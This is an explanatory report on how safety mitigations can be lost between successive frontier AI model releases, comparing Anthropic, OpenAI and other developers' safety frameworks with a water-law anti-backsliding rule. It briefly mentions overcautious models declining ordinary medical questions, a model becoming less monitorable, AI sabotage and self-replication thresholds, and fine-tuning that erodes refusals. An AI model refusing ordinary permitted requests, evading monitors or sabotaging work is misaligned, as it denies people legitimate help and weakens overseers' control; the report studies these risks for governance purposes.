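# Preventing safety mitigations from being dropped across successive frontier AI model releases

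## What carries over from one model to the next, and how it can be lost

A safety mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure that lowers the risk from an AI model. It may be training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on what users type and what the model answers, a limit on who gets access, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Developers frequently replace their most capable models, called frontier models. For example, Anthropic published the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Each time developers replace a model, they keep some safeguards, rebuild others, and change or drop the rest. A regression is a measured decline in safety from one version to the next. A non-regression rule would forbid developers to release a model with less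 protection than an earlier one had, except on stated grounds.

### How a new release comes about

Developers build a model in two stages. They first pretrain it on very large collections of text and other data, which produces a base model with broad abilities but no built-in safety behaviour. They then use post-training to shape how the model responds. In this stage, the model is trained to imitate example answers and, through reinforcement learning, to give answers like those that people or other AI systems have rated highly.

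A release can start at any point along this path. The developer may pretrain a new base model and repeat all of the post-training. It may instead train an existing model further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes a programming model built on an update to the company's existing reasoning model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an October update to two models that kept their names. The developer may also leave the weights alone and change the configuration. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses far more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI tested it separately only where it thought the difference mattered, as the blogger thezvi reported in *GPT 5.5*.

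### What each kind of mitigation depends on

The effects of safety training are stored in a model's weights, so a model with new weights lacks them until the developer repeats the training. The developer can reuse the same example refusals, written principles and reward signals, but the results can differ considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, trained with new techniques, refused 91.5%. The refusal rate rose in this case, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will.

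Further training of an existing model can also weaken its safety behaviour. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on two small open models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, succeeded more often even after training on ordinary datasets such as mathematics problems and computer code. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. According to explanations collected from other work in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training is easy to overwrite because it acts mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small share of the model's parameters. The literature review in *Fine-Tuning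 Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) adds that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm. The models in *Unforgotten Safety* were small, and a frontier developer can repeat its safety training after any other training. These results therefore don't show how much safety behaviour frontier releases lose, but they are a reason to measure refusals again in every version.

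A filter is often a separate classifier that the developer can attach to the next model, but its settings carry over less well. Every filter trades recall (how much harmful use it catches) against precision (how rarely it blocks harmless use), and a balance that suited one model may be wrong for a successor with different abilities. Some filters also depend on the model's internals. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate results of its computation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version, although this can be quick. The cyber filter described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines both types. A probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic kept the same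 blocking policy for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, but temporarily set a wider safety margin while it worked on false alarms, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). The same written policy can therefore block more or less from one release to the next.

Monitoring can similarly become less effective from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that an overseer watching the model work was less able to detect misbehaviour. This happened even though the company had removed no monitors and had extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

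The company limits access and protects the weights through its accounts, servers and staff procedures, so a new model on the same servers gets the same protections. Those protections may no longer be strong enough, because a more capable model is more valuable to thieves.

Written policy is the most durable layer. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger mitigations. The developer tests whether a model crosses a threshold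 and, if it does, applies the mitigations and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Models that Anthropic treats as having this ability get its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures. The developer reports its tests and mitigations in a system card that it publishes with the model. A framework stays in force until the developer rewrites it, and all twelve companies provide for updates.

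### An invented example

Suppose a developer offers model A, which refuses 95 of every 100 harmful biology requests in the developer's tests. A filter blocks nine in ten of the answers that slip through, so about one request in 200 gets a usable answer. A's weights are stored on well-secured servers. The developer now trains model B from a new base model.

B inherits the servers, the rules on which staff can reach them, the safety framework and the list of forbidden uses. The developer also still has the example refusals, the filter's training data and the test questions. It must use these to train B to refuse, refit any part of the filter that reads activations, and choose new cut-off points. Suppose the refusal training works less well this time and B refuses only 80 in 100 harmful requests. If the filter performs exactly as before, one request in 50 now gets an answer, four times as many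 as with A. If B also knows more biology than A, each of those answers is more useful to an attacker.

Most of A's test results no longer apply at this point. Its refusal rate, jailbreak resistance and dangerous-capability scores all describe A's weights. The filter's catch rate on answers no longer applies either, because B writes different answers. Its catch rate on users' questions may still hold if that part of the filter does not read the model's activations. A break-in test of the servers stays valid as long as the servers and the likely attackers stay the same. The developer has to repeat any test of the refusals and filter together, since parts that work separately can fail in combination.

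Developers also carry over conclusions. Anthropic (2026) had found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher thresholds for weapons and for automated research, and it drew the same conclusion for Claude Sonnet 5.5 because that model was less capable on most tests. For the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests of chemical and biological ability, without human experts and participants. Inferring from a more capable model's results saves a lot of work and is usually reasonable, but the inference is weaker when abilities do not rise together. For example, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the larger Opus 5 on one part of one test, though it struggled to design new sequences from its predictions.

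### Ways a mitigation can lapse

- Training does not reproduce it. The developer repeats the safety training on a new base and gets weaker refusals.
- The developer removes it on evidence that it is no longer needed. Microsoft's framework expects that advances in evaluation and mitigation may make some existing requirements unnecessary.
- The developer replaces it with something it claims is equivalent, such as a probe in place of a separate classifier. The claim is only as good as a test of both against the same attacks.
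- The developer redefines the threshold. Magic, a company that builds coding models, reserves the right to raise the benchmark score at which its full set of dangerous-capability tests begins.
- The developer drops a whole category of risk from its framework, and the tests and safeguards for that category lose their basis.
- "Will" becomes "may" in the text. xAI's framework, for instance, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".
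- The developer changes the test. Anthropic dropped the CyberGym benchmark for Opus 5 as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the result to separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one.
- The developer classes the release as too minor to assess. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full assessment needed no further testing.
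- The developer invokes a competitor clause, which lets it relax a requirement once a rival has released a comparable model without similar safeguards.
- The developer widens access. The model and its filter stay the same, but more people can use the model, fine-tune it or obtain an exemption from the filter.

These differ in how easily an outsider can notice them. A changed word in a framework is visible to anyone who compares the two texts. Weaker refusals show up only if someone measures them, and a developer may not do so for a release it considers minor. Whether they are noticed therefore depends largely on how a framework defines a minor release. In the Anthropic version just mentioned, "notably more capable" meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.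 OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers changes such as releasing a model's weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer fit. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. All three definitions are based on capability or conditions of use, so a version that is no more capable than the last but refuses less could be released under any of them without a new assessment.

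### When a lost mitigation is no loss of safety

A filter may be redundant because another layer already stops the same requests. It may also block people with good reasons to ask. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of models so cautious that they decline ordinary medical questions. Removing such a filter can make the model more useful without increasing the risk.

Claude Opus 5 is a real case that is hard to classify. Anthropic gave it the cyber filter of Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, but now lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. The company's reason was that programmers need this to secure their own software. It still blocks searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, which attackers more commonly do. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, wrote that the filter triggers 85% less often than Fable 5's, partly because of this change. That figure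 doesn't measure how many of the newly allowed searches come from attackers. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, against 132 for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, and 2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has a looser filter than Fable 5, but it is also far more capable than Opus 4.8, the model it upgrades, and Anthropic chose its safeguards accordingly.

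Whether protection fell depends on the baseline, meaning the earlier model, test set and score that the new release is compared with. Claude Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026, after Opus 5.5, with narrower biological filters, which Anthropic justified by saying the smaller model was less capable. A rule against weakening safeguards from one release to the next would forbid this, but a rule against increasing the remaining risk would allow it, provided the capability tests are right.

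### Four views on who may loosen a safeguard

People disagree about who may decide to drop a mitigation, and on what grounds. Supporters of fixed commitments want developers to adopt safeguards they cannot later loosen, because a company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to loosen them. Supporters of revisable policies reply that early rules are based on poor knowledge of the risks, and want developers to publish each change with the reasons for it. Others would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other available models already pose, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Those who favour law want a minimum that applies to every developer and that no developer can revise.

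This is partly a dispute about values, but much of it depends on facts. If newer models often behave less safely than the ones they replace, the case for rules that developers cannot waive is stronger. Published reasons are of little use if old and new releases cannot be compared because the tests have changed, or if outsiders cannot tell when a company has weakened its written commitments. The need for law depends in part on whether companies followed their own rules in 2026, when those rules delayed releases.

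## The case for commitments that cannot be loosened

The argument for fixed commitments starts with timing. A developer writes its safety rules months or years before it needs them, when strict rules are easy to adopt. It has to apply them when it has a finished model, waiting customers and rivals about to release theirs. If the developer can rewrite a rule at that point, the argument goes, the rule will hold only when the developer would have done the same thing without it.

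The problem grows over a long series of releases, because each model tends to become the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model answers 10% more harmful requests than the one before. Each decline may seem too small to justify delaying a release, but after seven releases the number has almost doubled. Comparing every release with the same starting point would catch this drift, which a rule that tolerates small declines from one model to the next would miss.

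A binding promise also affects what a company does long before a release. If the company cannot train its next model until certain protections exist, the people building them have a strong claim on staff and money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts this effect among the policy's past successes, although the company no longer relies on hard commitments to produce it. Promises to pause also give outsiders evidence that a developer is serious, because keeping them would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a review of the first safety frameworks, describes them as costly signals for this reason.

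### How the if-then commitment worked

With an if-then commitment, a developer agrees in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. The commitment requires little of developers until the ability appears, so people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on it.

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its RSP on this idea, with advice from the organisation now called METR. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase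 the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft of the weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of that level. Deployment measures, such as misuse detection and expert attempts to break the safeguards, had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. If Anthropic became able to build more capable models before it could meet these requirements, it would pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

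The policy had to trigger the pause before a model became dangerous, so Anthropic aimed for a model to fail its tests at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It repeated the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, a model would narrowly pass one test and have almost four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still be only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

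When a test gave a warning and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If it found the test too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

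By version 2.2, the levels in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described sets of safeguards rather than types of model, and capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If it could not apply the ASL-3 safeguards at once, it could use simpler interim measures, but only if they gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

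These commitments were never completely fixed. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen them substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. The Federation of American Scientists objected that this could undermine the other promises, since the company could at any time point to someone it considered reckless. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. In February 2026, version 3.0 ended the commitment to pause even if other developers continued.

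### Three rules that sound alike

"No release may be less protected than the last" can mean at least three things, and Anthropic's policies contain an example of each.

- **Keep the same measures.** The developer must carry every safeguard over to the next model. The levels in version 1.0 worked this way as models became more dangerous: an ASL-3 model needed all the ASL-2 deployment measures as well as the new ones.
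- **Keep the same measured protection.** The developer may replace a safeguard if the new one performs at least as well. Version 3.0 still contains a promise of this kind, to keep measures "equally or more robust" than the existing ASL-3 protections.
- **Keep the remaining risk below a fixed limit.** The developer may change anything as long as the danger left over after all safeguards stays under a set level. Version 2.2 promised to keep risks at "acceptable levels", although it gave no number.

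A hypothetical example shows how much these rules can differ. A developer offers model A behind a filter that stops 99% of dangerous biology requests. Suppose 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, so ten get through. Model A's knowledge is limited, so its help turns a failed project into a successful attack in only one case out of 10,000. The expected number of attacks due to the model is therefore 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.001 a year, which is below the developer's limit of 0.01.

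Model B replaces A behind the same filter, which still stops 99% of requests. B is much more capable in biology, and its help is decisive in one case out of 100. The expected number of attacks is now 10 × 1/100, or 0.1 a year. The developer has kept the filter, and its measured protection hasn't changed, but the risk is now a hundred times higher and ten times the limit. To get back to the limit, the filter would have to let through only one request in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

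The rules can also conflict in the other direction, as with the narrower biological filters on the less capable Claude Haiku 5.5. A rule that requires keeping specific measures would also stop a developer from replacing an old filter with a better one.

A rule about measures is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they only need to know whether a safeguard is still there. A rule about measured protection requires tests that give comparable results for both models. A limit on remaining risk addresses what people care about, but nobody knows the numbers used in the example above. The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had declared how much risk it was willing to accept, and that there was no established scientific method for measuring that risk. Supporters of fixed commitments therefore have to choose between a rule they can enforce and a rule that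 tracks the danger, or combine the two.

### A precedent from water law

Factories and sewage works that discharge into US waters need a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant they may release. In 1987 Congress added an anti-backsliding provision to the Clean Water Act, section 402(o), which is codified in Title 33 of the U.S. Code. It bars the authorities from weakening a permit's limits when they renew, reissue or modify it, except on listed grounds.

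The provision covers two kinds of limit. The first is a limit that an official set for a plant by professional judgement because no national guideline existed yet. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later issues a less strict guideline, the plant generally has to keep its stricter limit. The second is a limit based on the quality of the water that receives the discharge or on a state treatment standard. The authorities may relax it if the water already meets its quality standard and the change fits the state's policy against degrading clean water. If the water does not meet the standard, the new limit must still ensure that it will, unless the state changes the official use of that water.

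The law also allows a weaker limit if a plant has changed substantially, if new information would have justified a weaker limit from the start, or if the authorities made a technical or legal mistake. It makes further exceptions for events outside the plant's control that it cannot reasonably remedy, and for certain variances available elsewhere in the Act. A plant may also get a weaker limit if it installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet its limit. The new limit may then reflect what the plant achieved.

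Two restrictions keep these exceptions narrow. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so a plant cannot get a weaker limit just because the way of measuring has changed. Also, no exception allows a limit weaker than the current national guidelines, or one that would cause a violation of the water quality standard.

In *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, the EPA official James Elder gives examples of requests to weaken permit limits. In one, a factory's permit allows 1,000 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, but the factory discharges 6,000 and asks for that as its limit because it has installed and properly run the required equipment. Elder says no, even though an exception might otherwise apply, because the water would then fail its quality standard. In another, a sewage works wants a weaker ammonia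 limit because it has new data on water flow. The water meets the ammonia standard and would continue to do so. Elder answers "possibly", depending on the state's policy for clean water.

The law's ban on backsliding applies to limits on what comes out of the pipe, so it resembles a rule about measured protection. The law's floor resembles a limit on remaining risk.

### Grounds for retiring an AI mitigation

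A developer could adopt a similar list for its own safeguards. The table adapts the main grounds in the U.S. Code to AI.

| Ground in water law | Equivalent for an AI mitigation | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has changed substantially | The new model lacks the dangerous ability, or the product no longer offers the risky use | Weak results even without refusal training and with the tools a real attacker would have |
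| New information | The threat is smaller than the developer believed, or society's defences have improved | Evidence about attackers or defences that did not exist when the developer adopted the mitigation |
| Technical mistake | The mitigation never reduced the risk, or the threshold was in the wrong place | Results of the same attacks with and without the mitigation |
| Events outside the plant's control | A supplier withdraws a tool that the mitigation depends on | That no substitute exists, with an end date for the exemption |
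| Proper equipment, but the limit is still out of reach | No equivalent: the developer has to wait | Not applicable |

The last row deliberately departs from the water law precedent, which lets a plant keep running at the level its operator can reach with best efforts. The original RSP instead committed Anthropic to pause if it could not get its safeguards ready in time.

A rule that new test methods cannot justify weaker protections matters even more for AI than for water. Developers replace their tests often, and a model may look safer on a new test only because the test is different. Under a rule modelled on the water law, a developer could adopt better tests but could not cite a change of test as a reason to drop a safeguard.

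The exception for events outside a developer's control would be the most disputed, because a company could claim that a rival's release of an unprotected model is such an event. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ruled this out. Anthropic said it might lower a model's safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but it did not count other companies' language models, because doing so would invite a "race to the bottom". By version 2.2, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. Commitments that cannot be loosened would have to exclude this exception, since a developer could almost always cite a competitor.

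The developer should carry the burden of proof because it has the test results and gains from the change. If the evidence is unclear, the mitigation should stay. Anthropic used the same default for capability thresholds in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Deciding who should judge the evidence is harder. A plant operator asks a state or federal authority for a weaker limit, but under version 2.2 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed policy changes and the company's own board approved them. An outside reviewer with access to the unpublished tests and the power to reject a change would be closer to the arrangement for plants.

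Even then, the analogy is imperfect. A milligram of ammonia does the same harm before and after a plant renews its permit, so an unchanged limit allows the same harm as before, but an unchanged filter can allow far more harm when the model behind it is more capable, as with models A and B. Filters also face attackers who keep looking for ways around them, which treatment plants do not, so protection can decline even if the developer changes nothing. Finally, AI has no agreed equivalent of the water quality standard, so an AI version of section 402(o) would prevent backsliding from one release to the next but would not set a minimum level of protection.

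### Locking in poor measures

Critics of fixed commitments say that early rules are often bad, and Anthropic's experience gives them good evidence. Anthropic's change log for version 2.2 lists several rules from 2023 that did not work well. The requirement to test every three months had pushed staff to run tests frequently instead of improving them. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It also gave up its fixed list of tests because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. A company permanently bound to the 2023 rules would have spent much effort on inferior tests.

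Supporters can reply that these are arguments against requiring a particular method, and that a commitment can instead require a particular level of protection. A developer could then test less often or use a different filter, as long as it showed that the protection was at least as strong. Supporters can also argue that an unnecessary safeguard costs money and annoys users until someone shows that it is unnecessary, but an attack that a missing safeguard would have prevented cannot be undone.

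This reply works well for test schedules and filters, but less well for thresholds. In version 1.0, a model that could do half of the self-replication tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards. From version 2.0, a similar level of autonomy only triggered further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that the original threshold had been a stopgap, and that it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3. That may well be right, but it changes how much protection a given ability requires, and Anthropic did not set out the evidence for its new belief in the change log. Under a list like the one above, Anthropic could still have made the change by showing that the old threshold was a mistake. This would have meant some delay and an outsider's scrutiny, which seems acceptable for a change of this kind.

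Commitments that leave more freedom over methods also depend more on who judges whether they have been met. Anyone with the results can check whether a model passed half of a fixed set of tasks. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic instead had to argue that the model was far enough from the threshold, and assessing that argument takes judgement.

### Rules that companies ignore

A second objection is that a company cannot really bind itself. If a rule becomes too burdensome, the company will break it, reinterpret it or abolish it, and a strict rule may even discourage it from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. The end of the pause commitment supports this objection. Anthropic withdrew it after about two years and five months, arguing that a developer who paused alone could leave the world less safe by letting less careful rivals set the pace, but it also wrote that this situation had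 not yet arisen.

Supporters of binding commitments argue that the rule was easy to abolish because the company that made it could also repeal it, so they would make repeal harder. A developer could write its safeguards into contracts with customers, require an outside body's consent to loosen them, or announce changes long before they take effect. Version 1.0 already included a plan to contractually require companies that distribute Anthropic's models to follow the same or similar safety measures. A list of permitted exceptions also helps, because a company with a legitimate way to correct a bad rule has less reason to ignore it. A company that openly breaks a rule attracts more attention than one that interprets a vague rule loosely.

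Attention alone may not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that voluntary frameworks depend on developers following their own principles, whereas governments can enforce public policy. Contracts and outside consent would make a commitment more durable, but a company must first choose to accept them, and it has the least reason to do so when competition is most intense.

A company can also hold back without a binding rule. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet safety and security standards it had just raised. Supporters of fixed commitments would welcome the delay, but they would point out that the company could lower those standards just as freely a few months later.

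## The case for revisable policies with published reasons

Supporters of revisable policies expect companies to change their safety rules and want them to do so publicly. They would let a developer drop or replace a safeguard when it learns something new, provided it publishes the new text, explains the change and reports how the change affects the risk. Outsiders can then criticise a bad reason, which damages the company's reputation. The main example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had revised it four times by July.

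### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem, which no developer can solve alone. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers. In its view, if a careful developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

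This argument assumes that rivals would carry on during a pause, and that the research and influence the company would lose are worth more than the risk it would avoid. Anthropic estimates neither the loss nor the risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), accept that the collective action problem is real. They also point out that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act on that problem.

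Anthropic's next argument concerns its own incentives. Under the old policy, once it declared that a model had reached a higher threshold, it had to introduce very expensive safeguards or pause. The people interpreting an ambiguous test therefore knew that one conclusion could delay the company by months. In Williams and Freund's summary of the argument, this discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a threshold, which could leave the public with a misleading picture of the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change in a blog post.

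Version 2.2 guarded against such wishful thinking by treating a threshold as crossed in doubtful cases, but Anthropic judged which cases were doubtful. The AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. Supporters of the rewrite can cite this as evidence that Anthropic was struggling to judge fairly a threshold that would be expensive to cross, while critics can reply that it removed the rule just as the rule was about to matter.

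Anthropic had similar trouble assessing biological risk. It explained in February that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported still gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading governments and other developers to do the same.

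Finally, Anthropic argues that plans for distant capabilities go out of date. It had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping that governments would help by the time it needed those levels. Federal action on AI safety was then slow. Some of the protections Anthropic had in mind may also be impossible for a single company to provide. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

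This last argument is a reason to avoid detailed promises about models several generations away, but not binding promises about the next one. By Anthropic's own account, the ASL-3 standard proved feasible at reasonable cost, and having to meet it pushed the company to build better filters.

### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The table follows the wording of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of mid-November 2026.

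| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections, or measures at least as robust | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires RAND's SL4 security standard |
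| People rely heavily on AI systems that could carry out sabotage | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| AI automates or dramatically accelerates research | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment and improve attacks on its own safeguards | Make a strong argument that neither states, nor company insiders, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

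Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. Its commitments are weakest for automated research, where it expects the most dangerous models and says it cannot promise any particular level of safety on its own. It commits most firmly to keeping safeguards that already exist. For example, a later Claude model that can help with known biological weapons must have protections as robust as its predecessors', but the policy sets no fixed limit on the remaining risk.

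Appendix A of the policy adds commitments that depend on what competitors do, including a promise to delay development in some circumstances if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

To keep up the internal pressure that hard commitments used to create, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic reports whether it has met them, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it could not achieve it.

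Anthropic had met two of its goals by 2 April. It had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and completed an internal report on whether changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These early results are positive, but they also show that the choice of goals matters a lot, because launching a project is much easier than making it work. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

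Another, harder goal was for Anthropic to develop an internal method of getting past its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties held between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal was substantial and Anthropic described the test in advance, but it also judged the result itself.

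### Risk Reports

Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that add significant risk. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months. Each report describes the threats, the models' abilities and the safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a model poses a significant risk, the company must acknowledge this even when competitors' models are just as dangerous.

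The policy's nearest equivalent to a non-regression rule applies to safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic must either keep to the description or record noteworthy changes and deviations, generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The company can therefore remove a safeguard without anyone's permission, but it must disclose the removal if it is noteworthy. Anthropic has considerable freedom to decide which changes are noteworthy, and temporary changes only have to be reported.

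In the earlier example, the expected number of attacks rose a hundredfold from model A to model B with the same filter in place. A fixed limit would have stopped B's release. A policy like Anthropic's would instead have required the developer to report the higher risk and argue that B's benefits outweighed it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and the decisions that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

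Outside review is automatic only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met, and its executives, its board or the Trust can each find that the second is met. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review whenever the Trust requests one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic may withhold information from them only for legal reasons. In a public review, they publish their findings, including their view of what Anthropic removed from the public version, but may not reveal confidential information. When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic said that none of its current models required outside review, although it was already running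 trials.

### The promises version 3.0 withdrew

Williams and Freund compared version 3.0 with its predecessor and found that Anthropic had loosened several commitments:

- **The pause.** Karnofsky called the end of this commitment the biggest change.
- **Higher tiers.** The old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond current models. The new one covers only the next level.
- **Future security.** Protection against theft of the weights by state-level attackers, RAND's SL4, is now only a recommendation to the industry.
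- **Automated research.** A single threshold, doubling the pace of AI progress, replaced AI R&D-4 and the higher AI R&D-5. Reaching AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to present a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.
- **Categories of risk.** Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the policy, as did references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. It gave no explanation.

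None of these changes removed a safeguard that was in use at the time. Claude had the same ASL-3 protections on 25 February as on 23 February. Anthropic had instead withdrawn promises of stronger protections for later models.

Withdrawing a promised safeguard can have the same result as weakening an existing one. Suppose a developer promises a second filter for any model that can design new pathogens, cancels the promise in spring, and releases such a model in autumn with only the original filter. The developer has kept every existing safeguard, but the model has less protection than the developer once said it would need. Comparing current safeguards with earlier ones would not alone reveal this, so outsiders also have to track promises about models that do not exist yet.

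People may also have acted on such promises, and a published explanation does not undo their decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of breaking commitments that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

### From rejection to qualified support

Williams and Freund at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of the commitment would have drawn intense scrutiny, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting the same risk would draw as much.

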